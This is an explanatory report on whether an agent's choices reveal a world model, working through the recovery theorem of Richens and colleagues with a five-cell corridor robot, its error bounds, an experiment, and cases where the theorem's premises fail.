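# Whether behaviour can show that a system has a world model, and what recovery results assume

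## What a world model is and what a behavioural test can observe

A world model is a system's knowledge of how its environment changes in response to actions. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Engineers later built such models into controllers and game-playing programs, so they know where the model is in those systems. Designers did not build one into most of today's neural networks, but a network may have acquired one while learning to act well. People who want to know whether it has, usually to predict what it will do in new situations, often cannot look inside it and have to rely on its behaviour. Since 2024 a series of theorems has shown that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent are enough to compute an approximate model of its environment.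 What those theorems prove about the agent depends a good deal on what "has a world model" means.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

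### A robot in a corridor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can try to move left or right, but if the move fails, it stays where it is. A move off either end (left from cell 1 or right from cell 5) takes it back to the middle, cell 3. The layout comes from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). We assume, for illustration, that right moves work nine times in ten and left moves six times in ten.

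The robot's position is the *state*, and left and right are the *actions*. The *transition function*, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. Here P(4 | 3, right) = 0.9 and P(3 | 3, right) = 0.1, and the whole function is a table of fifty such numbers, most of them zero. With the table, one can calculate without moving the robot that four right moves in a row take it from cell 1 to cell 5 with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation to this table whose error stays within a stated bound, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

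A *history* is the record of cells visited and actions taken so far, such as cell 3, right, cell 4, left, cell 3. A *policy* is a rule that maps a history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. The current cell is not always enough to choose an action, because some tasks have to be done in order. A robot that must visit cell 1 and then cell 5 should go left from the middle if it hasn't yet visited cell 1, and right if it has. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a stated goal as input, so an evaluator can give the same robot many different goals.

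Suppose the robot's goal is to reach either end and be back in the middle on the next step, with a single try at the jump. It succeeds with probability 0.6 if it heads left and 0.9 if it heads right. A robot that always makes the best choice will head right, so an onlooker who knows the goal can infer that right moves are at least as reliable as left ones without measuring either. The recovery theorem is a more elaborate version of this inference, and it depends on the robot being good at the task. If the robot's chance of success may fall short of the best achievable chance by a third, heading left is also acceptable, since 0.6 is two thirds of 0.9. Its direction then no longer shows which moves are more reliable. The fractional shortfall from the best achievable chance is called *regret*, written δ.

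So far the robot has always received its exact position. Cifuentes also considers a faulty sensor that sometimes returns an error message instead of the cell. The sensor's output is then called an *observation*. The robot's history consists of observations and actions, and the robot may not be able to tell whether its last move worked. Under this *partial observability*, "world model" will mean an approximation to the probabilities of future observations given actions.

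### Where things stand and what happens next

In the corridor example, "world model" can mean an estimate of which cell the robot is in, which is a representation of the state, or the table of transition probabilities, which is a model of the dynamics. A robot can have one without the other. It can track its position perfectly with no information about how often its moves fail, or it can have the full table but be unable to track its position because its sensor is dead.

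Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes how the computer scientist Jacob Andreas orders models of the solar system by the questions they can answer. A look-up table holds memorised answers to a fixed list of queries. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but predicting where Mercury will be tomorrow takes an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets. Only a simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A state representation is like a map. A transition function falls somewhere between the orrery and the simulator, because it covers the results of every action the robot can take but not the results of rebuilding the corridor.

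Papers switch between the two senses, sometimes within a page. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) opens by describing world models as internal representations of an environment's dynamics, but then looks for a representation of where objects are in three-dimensional space. Any representation it finds is evidence about state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) draws the distinction more clearly, treating observation, state and dynamics as separate constituents. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they mean a predictive model that an agent could plan with. The Shanghai team instead puts understanding the present situation first and treats prediction as serving that understanding.

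*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model explicit if the agent can query it directly to simulate what comes next, and implicit if the predictive structure is embedded in a policy or a learned representation, with no separate dynamics function to call. Disputes over whether a system has a world model are nearly all about implicit ones.

### A definition that looks inside

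*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) is the most careful attempt to define the state sense. It covers only what it would take for a network to represent the state of the world, and leaves the effects of actions to future work.

An observation process α turns a world W into input data X, as a camera turns a living room into an image. The network computes intermediate activations Z from X using a function f₁, then computes outputs Y from Z. The activations contain a world model M if there are simple functions φ, from the world to M, and g, from the activations to M, that give the same result: φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))). Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner, where M is the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. In the corridor, M would be the cell number, and g would compute that number from the activations.

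The function g has to be simple, because if it could be any function, practically every network would contain a model of practically everything. Researchers usually choose a linear function, as they do when they fit a *probe*, a small model that reads information from a network's activations. Some trivial cases still qualify, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them.

A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function reads it straight off the input. Suppose the corridor robot gets an overhead picture in which it is the one bright spot. A weighted sum of the pixels already gives the cell number, so we learn nothing about what the network has done by finding that number in its activations. Earlier researchers found linear maps of world geography inside language models, but statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of such facts. Li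 and colleagues hold that showing those maps were learned in their sense would take more work.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function reads it off the output either. A network whose job is to print the cell number has to contain the cell number, and nobody should be impressed. (Other authors use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

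The model must also be *causal*, meaning that the state of M determines some varying aspect of the output. For example, a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A model that determined the whole output would be causally *complete*, but Li and colleagues think a system like ChatGPT is unlikely ever to have one. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most *local* world models, which hold for some subset of situations.

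This definition deliberately gives behaviour almost no role. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. That seems right if the dispute is about how a system works. But the definition has a gap concerning action, because a corridor robot could meet all of these conditions with its cell number and still contain nothing about the 0.9 and the 0.6. A system could therefore satisfy this definition, the one used by Richens and colleagues, or both.

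### Three claims in one sentence

"The agent has a world model" can make at least three claims, and it helps to give them names.

The *information claim* is that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the true environment's dynamics. If an evaluator could look up the robot's action under every goal, a fixed procedure would return numbers close to 0.9 and 0.6. The claim requires very little of the agent's internal structure, since an enormous look-up table that stored the right action for each goal and history would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about a related theorem on causal models, which leaves open whether or how the agent represents the model.

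The *as-if claim* is that the agent behaves as though it held certain beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give an example in the style of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce. They represent the agent's supposed beliefs with a mathematical model that tracks its behaviour, and say they take no view on its actual cognitive architecture. The beliefs can be false. A robot that heads left for the jump acts as if left moves were the reliable ones, and a model fitted to its choices would be its *subjective model*, which in this case is wrong about the corridor. As-if claims are also easy to make. Richens and colleagues observe that one may be able to assign a world model and a set of preferences even to a policy that picks actions purely at random.

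The *internal claim* is that some part of the system encodes the dynamics and that the system uses this part to produce its behaviour. If this were true of the corridor robot, it would contain a quantity that represents how reliable right moves are, and lowering that quantity from 0.9 to 0.3 would make the robot go left.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the last two differ as much as they seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), representationalists hold that believing something involves having a representation of it that is ready for use in inference and deliberation. Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in the right pattern, and he accepts that a sophisticated enough chess machine would have them. He also accepts that two incompatible interpretations of the same behaviour can be equally good, with no fact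 to settle which is right. An evaluator who only wants to predict a system's behaviour in familiar conditions can probably accept this too, but one who wants to find a false belief and edit it cannot.

One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. The look-up table satisfies the information claim with no internal model in any interesting sense. Conversely, a robot could hold an accurate table of transition probabilities and plan so badly with it that its choices reveal little about the table. Richens and colleagues concede that their procedure might miss such a model where a probe would find it. The later sections examine which kinds of data can support which claim.

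### What an evaluator can collect

A *behavioural test* uses only a system's inputs and outputs, never its weights or activations. Such tests can use four kinds of data, each of which gives the evaluator something that the weaker kinds lack.

Logs of past actions are the weakest evidence of a world model. Cifuentes describes two policies for keeping the robot near the middle of the corridor. Both step right from cell 3 and left from cell 4, but they differ at the ends. In cell 5, for instance, one walks back to the left and the other jumps off to the right. If the robot starts in the middle, neither policy ever takes it to an end, so an evaluator could not tell them apart even from a log of a million steps. The evaluator can also use a log to count how often right moves succeed, but that count measures the corridor rather than the robot's knowledge of it, since a robot following a blind rule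 would have left the same record.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that, in general, any number of passively watched episodes can leave open how much of an agent's performance is due to its world model, because the possible worlds may differ only in what follows from actions the agent never tries. A similar problem arose in practice in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), where a network learned to infer what other agents could see by watching them move. The agents' past behaviour did little to distinguish those with a 7×7 field of view from those with a 9×9 one.

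An agent's responses to goals chosen by the evaluator are much better evidence. The evaluator also supplies a history and records the action, and can therefore test the ends of the corridor whether or not the robot would ever go there. But these responses cannot guarantee that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if the agent's competence in the real environment is not guaranteed, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy looks competent. A model recovered from the policy may then do no more than make the agent's actions look rational.

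Choice probabilities matter for agents that randomise. Suppose the corridor robot chooses an end once, at the start, and goes right with probability q. Its chance of making the jump is 0.6 + 0.3q, so q must be at least 0.7 for the robot to stay within 10% of the best achievable 0.9. A single run might show the less likely direction, whereas q shows which direction the robot favours and how strongly. An evaluator can read this probability directly if the system reports it, and otherwise estimate it from repeated queries. However, Cifuentes notes that an agent that only has to achieve half the best possible success rate can split its choice evenly on every either-or question, in which case the evaluator learns nothing from the probabilities.

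The strongest data come from changing the environment and observing how the system's behaviour changes. If the corridor floor is wet, so that right moves work only half the time, and the robot can detect the water, a robot with a fixed habit of moving right towards the jump will keep doing so. A robot whose choices depend on how water affects its moves will turn left. Behaviour on the dry floor may not distinguish the two. Bellot and colleagues give a medical example in which an AI has learned the exact effect of each treatment on the patients it has seen, and then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two internal models can agree on everything observed so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients.

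Alterations can also expose a weakness that doesn't show in ordinary use. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 on a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers blocked one per cent of the streets at random, its performance fell sharply.

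## How a world model is read off a capable agent's choices

The corridor robot's choice of which end to head for showed only that right moves were at least as reliable as left ones. An evaluator who wants a number, such as 0.9, can get it from choices of the same kind by offering the robot bets on how often a move will succeed over many attempts. A robot that is good at its job backs the likelier side of each bet, and the point at which it changes sides depends on the move's true chance of success. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. (This is the conference version of the paper whose definition of a world model appears above. The other version adds Bellot as an author and changes "need" to "contain".)

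The theorem covers only agents that choose deterministically in a finite, fully observed environment and look more than one step ahead. If such an agent's regret stays below some δ on every goal up to a certain depth, a fixed procedure can estimate every transition probability from the agent's choices, with an error that shrinks as the depth grows.

### Goals made of repeated attempts

Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They need only three of its time words. *Now* refers to the current step, *Next* to the step after it, and *Eventually* to any step from now on. A sub-goal combines one of these words with a set of acceptable states and actions, as in "eventually be in cell 3 and move right". A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is its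 goal depth. Several sequential goals joined by "or" form a composite goal, which the agent meets by completing any one of them.

The first time the agent achieves an *Eventually* sub-goal, the next sub-goal on the list becomes active. If that is a *Next* sub-goal and the agent misses it, the whole list fails. Without this rule, the robot could meet "be in cell 3 and move right, then be in cell 4" by trying until it worked, and its choices would depend very little on how often right moves fail.

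Suppose now that a fault in the corridor floor makes right moves from cell 3 succeed only three times in ten. The evaluator doesn't know this and wants to find p = P(4 | 3, right). Each attempt consists of two sub-goals. The first is to eventually be in cell 3 and move right, and the second is to be in cell 4 on the next step (a success) or anywhere else (a failure). A record of three attempts, such as success, failure, failure, is therefore a sequential goal with six sub-goals. "At most one success in three attempts" is a composite goal, which the robot meets by producing any record with no successes or one.

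The evaluator then gives the robot an either-or goal about m attempts and a threshold k. The robot can meet it in two ways:

- open with a right move, then make m attempts with at most k successes;
- open with a left move, then make m attempts with more than k successes.

The robot's first move only commits it to one side. It doesn't affect the attempts that follow, and any two different actions would work.

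The m attempts need 2m sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so the goal depth is 2m + 1. Cifuentes counts the same way. Richens and colleagues use n for the goal depth when they state the theorem, but for the number of attempts when they prove it. From here on, m is the number of attempts and n is the goal depth, so n = 2m + 1.

After the opening move, the robot cannot influence the count of successes. Each attempt is the same action in the same cell, and it succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The robot only has to keep returning to cell 3, which it can always do because every cell is reachable from every other and the goal sets no deadline. The number of successes X therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The best achievable chance of winning is P(X ≤ k) on one side of the bet and P(X > k) on the other.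 Navigation is easy, so only the first decision requires any knowledge of p.

### Where the agent switches

With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, the two sides compare as follows.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | left |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | left |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | left |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | right |
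| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | right |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | right |

An optimal robot moves left first when k is 2 or less and right first when k is 3 or more. It switches at the median of the binomial distribution, which is the smallest k for which the probability that X ≤ k is at least one half. The median is always within one of the mean, mp, so dividing the switching point by m gives roughly p. Here the switch falls between 2 and 3 successes out of ten, so the estimate of p is between 0.2 and 0.3.

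The whole procedure, for any environment that meets the theorem's conditions, goes like this:

1. Choose a state s, an action a and an outcome s′, along with a second action b and a number of attempts m.
2. Set k to 0.
3. Give the agent the either-or goal "open with a and get at most k successes, or open with b and get more than k", where a success means that action a in state s leads to s′.
4. Record the agent's first action and ignore everything after it.
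5. If the first action was b, raise k by one and go back to step 3. If it was a, call the current threshold k*.
6. Estimate P(s′ | s, a) as (k* − ½)/m, or as 0 if k* is 0.
7. Repeat for every other combination of state, action and outcome.

The loop always ends, because m attempts can't produce more than m successes. When k reaches m, any agent with regret below 1 has to start with a.

In the example, k* is 3 and the estimate is 0.25. A direct calculation shows that the median count in ten attempts is 3 for every p between about 0.26 and 0.355, so the estimate is just below that range. An evaluator who trusts the robot to be optimal could therefore do a little better than the formula in step 6, though the difference shrinks as m grows.

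The evaluator sees only the robot's opening moves, made before any attempt has taken place. Unlike someone counting outcomes in a log, the evaluator never sees a right move succeed or fail, so whatever the evaluator learns about p must already have been in the policy. The evaluator must also know the goal and be sure that the robot is pursuing it. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, inferring an unknown goal from known dynamics.

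### How many questions it takes

Each question has two sensible answers, so it yields at most one bit of information. Richens and colleagues point out that the evaluator can halve the range of thresholds with each question instead of testing them one at a time. With 50 attempts, six questions are enough for one transition. This works even for an imperfect agent that wavers between the two answers near the switching point. The proof needs only two neighbouring thresholds where the agent opens with b at the lower one and a at the higher one, and a halving search always ends at such a pair.

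Still, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) say the agent must be competent on a number of goals equal to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 101, that is about 200,000 goals. The procedure also estimates each probability separately, so the probabilities of an action's outcomes may not add up to one, and an evaluator who wants to simulate the environment will have to rescale them.

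The policy of an agent with one ordinary goal contains too little information for an observer to learn the same things from it. A post on the forum LessWrong explains a result for agents that maximise a single reward depending on the state. In almost any environment, such an agent is optimal only if it picks the one right action in each state. An observer who initially considers all environments equally likely therefore gains log₂ of the number of actions, in bits, for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the total is about 46 bits, while the environment has 2,000 unknown probabilities. Either-or goals avoid this limit because each one requires a fresh decision from the agent.

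### How large the error can be

Real agents are not optimal, and the theorem allows for this through the regret δ. An agent may choose the worse side of the bet as long as its chance there is at least (1 − δ) times the chance on the better side. In the example with ten attempts, the worse side at k = 2 has a chance of 0.383 and the better side 0.617, a shortfall of 38%. At k = 3 the shortfall is 46%. A robot with a regret of 0.3 must therefore make the same choices as an optimal one, and the evaluator gets the same estimate. With a regret of 0.5, the robot may choose either side at both of those thresholds, though not at 1 or 4, so the switching point can be 2, 3 or 4.

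The proof turns this into a general lower limit on both P(X ≥ k*) and P(X ≤ k*). At the threshold just below k*, the agent opened with b, so P(X ≥ k*) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X < k*). These two probabilities add to one, so P(X ≥ k*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The agent's choice of a at k* gives the same lower limit for P(X ≤ k*). For an optimal agent the limit is one half, which makes k* a median. The limit is 0.47 for δ = 0.1 and a third for δ = 0.5. In each case, k* cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution.

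How far out it can lie follows from a standard inequality named after Chebyshev. The chance that a random quantity lands t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same goes for landing below it. If k* lies t standard deviations from the mean, then 1/(1 + t²) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and rearranging gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(mp(1 − p)). Dividing by m, and replacing m with (n − 1)/2, produces the error bound in the theorem:

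|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This version of the bound uses k*/m as the estimate, without the half step. For p = 0.3 it gives these values.

| Attempts m | Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| 5,000 | 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

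The accuracy of the estimate of p depends mostly on the depth of the goals. Even an agent whose chance of success may fall 90% short of the best achievable on every goal gives p to within 0.065, if that holds for goals a thousand sub-goals deep. Halving the error takes four times the depth. The bound is loosest at p = 0.5, where the errors are about 9% larger than in the table.

The bound is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. An agent with regret below 1 never bets on something impossible, so its choices immediately reveal impossible transitions. However, the procedure can mistake very rare transitions for impossible ones. With 50 attempts, an optimal agent bets on "no successes" whenever p is below about 1.4%, and the estimate is then 0. A move that works one time in a hundred is therefore estimated never to work, and it takes about 70 attempts to tell the difference. This error is small by the theorem's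 standard, but it may matter to an evaluator who cares about rare accidents.

For a nearly optimal agent, the bound in the table is much too loose. With δ = 0 and 5,000 attempts, the bound is 0.006, but the true error cannot exceed 1/5,000, because the switching point is then the exact median, which lies within one success of the mean. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality applies whatever the shape of the distribution, including lopsided ones whose median is a whole standard deviation from the mean. A binomial distribution with many attempts is close to a symmetrical bell curve, so its median is very close to its mean.

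Richens and colleagues therefore give a second form of the bound for small δ and large n, which replaces Chebyshev's inequality with a bell-curve approximation. The error is then of order δ/√n plus 1/n. The 1/n part comes from the coarseness of whole-number thresholds and the imperfect fit of the bell curve. The δ/√n part comes from the agent's regret. An agent with small regret can choose wrongly only where the two sides are nearly even. This zone is about δ standard deviations wide, whereas the general bound allows at least one whole standard deviation however small δ is. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the constants in the proof give an error of about 0.006 at 500 attempts, compared with 0.021 under the general bound. The second form is ten times tighter at 5,000 attempts but hardly different at 50, so it helps an evaluator only when the agent has very low regret and can handle very long goals.

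### Other bets that work

The agent can be offered bets other than "at most k" against "more than k", and the choice of bet affects what the agent has to be good at. *World Models in Pieces* uses "exactly r successes" against "exactly r + 1". With m attempts, r + 1 successes are more likely than r precisely when p is greater than (r + 1)/(m + 1), so each answer places p above or below one of a set of evenly spaced thresholds. For the robot with p = 0.3 and ten attempts, the answers place p between 3/11 and 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.318, which is closer to the true value than the original procedure's 0.25.

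For δ below one half, the proven error bound for these goals has one term that shrinks like 1/m and another of about δp(1 − p) that does not shrink with depth. *World Models in Pieces* presents this as an improvement on the 1/√n of the original theorem, which it is for shallow goals or nearly optimal agents. But if δ is 0.1 and p is 0.3, the new bound never falls below 0.026, and the original bound is tighter from about 300 attempts on. The second term persists because neighbouring counts near the top of the bell curve are almost equally likely, so an agent with a little slack can mix them up over a band whose width is a fixed share of m.

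Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure based on unbroken runs. The evaluator first finds out whether the agent would rather bet on one success or one failure. The robot with p = 0.3 bets on failure. The evaluator then has it choose between ten failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, and k successes in a row. The robot prefers one success (0.3) or two (0.09) to the ten failures, but not three (0.027). The evaluator therefore treats the two bets as equally likely at the midpoint, two and a half successes, and solves for p, which gives an estimate of 0.276.

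Bets on runs are far shorter to write down because each has just one record on each side. In the original procedure, an either-or goal about ten attempts lists all 1,024 possible records, with 176 on one side and 848 on the other when k is 3, and the total doubles with each further attempt. Richens and colleagues describe the error bounds for the procedure using runs as weaker, but Cifuentes has since proved that such bets recover the transition probabilities with an error of order (log n)/n, again for δ below one half. Slack matters little here because each extra success in the run cuts the chance by a factor of more than three, and an agent that may fall 10% short cannot confuse options that far apart.

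The drawback is that long runs hardly ever happen. When p is 0.3, the chance of a hundred failures in a row is about 3 in 10¹⁶. The theorem still requires the agent to correctly prefer that run to a similarly unlikely run of successes, because regret is a fraction of the best achievable chance, however small that chance is. An agent that learns from its own successes would never get practice at this. The bets in the original procedure are cumbersome to state, but one side always has at least an even chance of success, so they concern outcomes an agent will actually meet.

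### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the run-based procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any given state. The agents learned from a record of random actions in this environment. The records ranged in length from 500 to 10,000 steps, and for each length the researchers trained ten agents on different records. They then put bets of different depths to every agent, from 10 up to 600, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. (Those depths are even numbers, and 2m + 1 is odd, so they may be counts of attempts. A factor of two would not change the pattern.)

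The recovered models got more accurate as the agents got better. The average error at the greatest depth was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 steps and 0.031 for those that had learned from 10,000. The researchers also worked out the greatest depth, n, at which each group of agents kept its average regret to 0.04. The error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, the same rate as in the theorem's general bound.

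This result does not show whether an agent trained without a world model would acquire one, because these agents had an explicit model by design. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its record and used the estimates to decide which side of a bet to take. The recovery procedure had no access to the estimates, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. Most of the remaining error seems to have come from the agents' estimates, which the procedure recovered quite precisely beyond depth 100. For agents with 500-step records, raising the depth from 10 to 600 only reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155, and for those with 10,000-step records nearly all the gain came before depth 100. The error at full depth fell by a factor of five when the record became twenty times longer, which is about what one expects when estimating frequencies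 from a growing sample.

The most surprising finding is that the recovered models were accurate on average even though, at every depth and for every length of training, the agents had a regret of 1, the worst possible, on some goals. The theorem gives no guarantee in that case, because its bound divides by 1 − δ, which is then zero.

The bets on runs probably explain much of this. Suppose a transition has probability 0.3, but an agent believes it is 0.31. Given a choice between betting on 600 failures in a row and 190 successes in a row, the agent picks the successes. The failures are actually more likely, and the agent's chance of winning is less than a millionth of what it could have been. Its regret on this goal is therefore 1 to six decimal places, although its estimate of the transition probability is off by only 0.01. At such depths, worst-case regret is a very harsh measure of what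 an agent knows, and an agent with an excellent model can still score badly on a few goals.

Letcher and colleagues have more direct evidence for agents that were not given a model, though they start from the agents' Q-values rather than their choices. Q-values are an agent's learned estimates of the total future reward that each action will bring under each goal. They depend on the values of the states the action may lead to, weighted by the transition probabilities. If the Q-values and rewards are known, the probabilities are the unknowns in a set of linear equations, one per goal. In a finite random environment, as many suitable goals as there are states are enough to determine the probabilities uniquely, and in practice fewer can be enough. From an agent trained to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, Letcher and colleagues extracted a model of the arm with a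 normalised squared error of about one part in 8,000. Controllers trained purely inside that model did nearly as well as possible at reaching target joint velocities, which had never been among the agent's goals. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. However, a Q-value carries more information than a choice, which is a single bit, and someone who can only watch what an agent does will not have access to it.

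## What the recovery theorem assumes about the agent and its world

The recovery procedure can turn a series of choices between bets into a probability only because the theorem's premises fix what each choice means. When a premise fails, the procedure still returns a number, and the number may look perfectly reasonable. In most of the failures below, the robot itself is flawless. (The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't randomise, sees the whole state and really pursues the goal that the evaluator states.)

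### Getting back for another try

The robot has to return to the cell under test for every attempt. Richens and colleagues prove that it can by constructing a route to that cell from every other state. If a move fails, the robot follows the route from wherever it has landed. It always has some chance of reaching the cell and there is no limit on its attempts, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. Its chance of winning then depends only on p, the probability of the transition under test. The argument requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other.

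With infinitely many states, the robot may never return to a state it has left, even if every state is reachable from every other. Suppose an endless icy corridor slopes down to the right, so that any move takes the robot one cell right with probability 0.7 and one cell left with probability 0.3. After sliding right, the robot gets back to the cell it left with a probability of only 3/7, but after sliding left it is certain to return. If the evaluator wants to know the probability of sliding right, a slide right counts as a success. A success leads to another attempt only three times in seven, so its weight in the bet is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, the same as a failure's. A flawless robot therefore bets as if successes and failures were equally likely, and with many attempts the estimate settles at 0.5 instead of 0.7. In general, if a success has probability p and the robot returns from it with probability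 r, but always returns from a failure, it bets as if p were pr/(pr + 1 − p).

A one-way door can produce a much larger error. Suppose a door opens nine times in ten when the robot pushes it, but the robot can't come back through. The evaluator offers the usual bets about ten attempts. Because the robot can't try again after a success, a record of ten attempts can contain at most one success, and only at the tenth attempt. When the threshold is 0, the robot bets on a success, because nine failures and then a success are more likely than ten failures. When the threshold is 1, it has to bet on "at most one", since more than one is impossible. The switching point is therefore 1, and the formula gives an estimate of (1 − ½)/10, or 0.05, for a door that opens 90% of the time. More attempts would lower the estimate further.

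The robot's policy may well still contain the door's probability. Suppose another move on the near side of the door works half the time, and the evaluator has already recovered that fact. The robot can then choose between getting through the door at the first push and getting more than k successes in ten tries of the other move. It prefers the door when k is 3, where the alternative has a 0.83 chance, but not when k is 2, where the chance is 0.95. The door's probability must therefore lie between 0.83 and 0.95. So reachability, together with the other premises, is enough for recovery, but it is not always necessary. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, keeps the reachability premise in a later version of the theorem because it lets the agent carry out the test goals from any starting state.

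### Constant probabilities and well-chosen states

The proof assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Suppose instead that the right move from cell 3 works nine times in ten by day and three times in ten at night, and that the robot knows the time. Because the goal sets no deadline, the robot waits for daylight if it has bet on many successes and for dark if it has bet on few. With ten attempts, the two bets compare as follows near the switching point.

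| Threshold k | At most k successes, at night | More than k successes, by day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.989 | 0.987 |

The robot switches at 6 and the estimate is 0.55, which is wrong at every hour of the day.

The evaluator can fix this by treating "cell 3 by day" and "cell 3 at night" as different states, each with constant probabilities. That works for changes that recur. But if the robot's motor is wearing out, each level of wear would have to be a separate state, and the robot could never return to an earlier one, which is the same problem as the one-way door.

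The repair also requires an evaluator who knows that the time of day matters. The procedure takes a state, an action and an outcome as inputs, so someone must already have divided the world finely enough into states. Suppose the evaluator's map of the original corridor shows cells 4 and 5 as one place, "the right end", and the evaluator wants to know how often a left move from there reaches the middle. It does so six times in ten from cell 4 but never from cell 5, where it leads to cell 4 at best. A robot can therefore guarantee "at most k successes" for every k by making every attempt from cell 5. A flawless robot chooses that option from the start, and the evaluator records a probability of 0.

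Researchers who train probes on labelled states also have to choose the states in advance. Richens and colleagues point out that some other methods for reading activations try to discover the states instead. The recovery procedure cannot do this, because the evaluator must be able to name a state to set a goal about it.

### No penalty for time

The proof also depends on the goals placing no value on speed. Suppose that when the robot presses a button, a chute in the floor opens half the time and drops the robot ten steps away from the button. Suppose also that at each step there is a one in ten chance that someone switches the robot off for good, which has the same effect as a penalty for delay. The robot survives the walk back with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A success now hurts the robot's chances more than a failure does, as on the icy slope. If the robot does its best under these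 conditions, the same formula puts the probability of the chute opening at 0.26, when it is actually 0.5.

An evaluator who knew the risk and the length of the walk could correct for this. Without that knowledge, the evaluator can't distinguish a reluctance to waste time from a belief that the chute seldom opens. Cifuentes raises a similar worry about partly observed worlds, where a time penalty might make the theorem false.

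### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound has n − 1 in its denominator, so it gives no information when the goal depth n is 1. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem that settles whether this is a weakness of the proof or a fact about short-sighted agents. It concerns an agent that is optimal for immediate outcomes and has no competence beyond them. Such a robot accepts any goal of the form "be in one of these cells on the next step" and picks the action most likely to achieve it. Its policy amounts to a table of the best action for each current cell and each set of target cells.

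The proof uses a world where all actions have the same effects. All actions are then equally good, so every policy is optimal. The probability of moving from one given state to another is the same for every action, but it can be anything from 0 to 1. Any policy the evaluator records is consistent with all of these values, so it sets no limit on any transition probability.

Nayebi's premises exclude the counterexample of a world where actions make no difference, but a world where they make a tiny difference shows the same thing. In the ordinary corridor, a right move from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.9. Suppose that 99 times in 100 a conveyor belt carries the robot from cell 3 to cell 4 whatever it does, and the rest of the time the corridor works as usual. A right move then reaches cell 4 with probability 0.999, and a left move with probability 0.99. Right is still better for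 reaching cell 4, and left for reaching cell 2. If the belt runs to cell 1 instead, a right move reaches cell 4 with probability 0.009, but the best actions are still the same. The belt adds the same amount to every action's chance of reaching a given cell, so it never changes which action is better.

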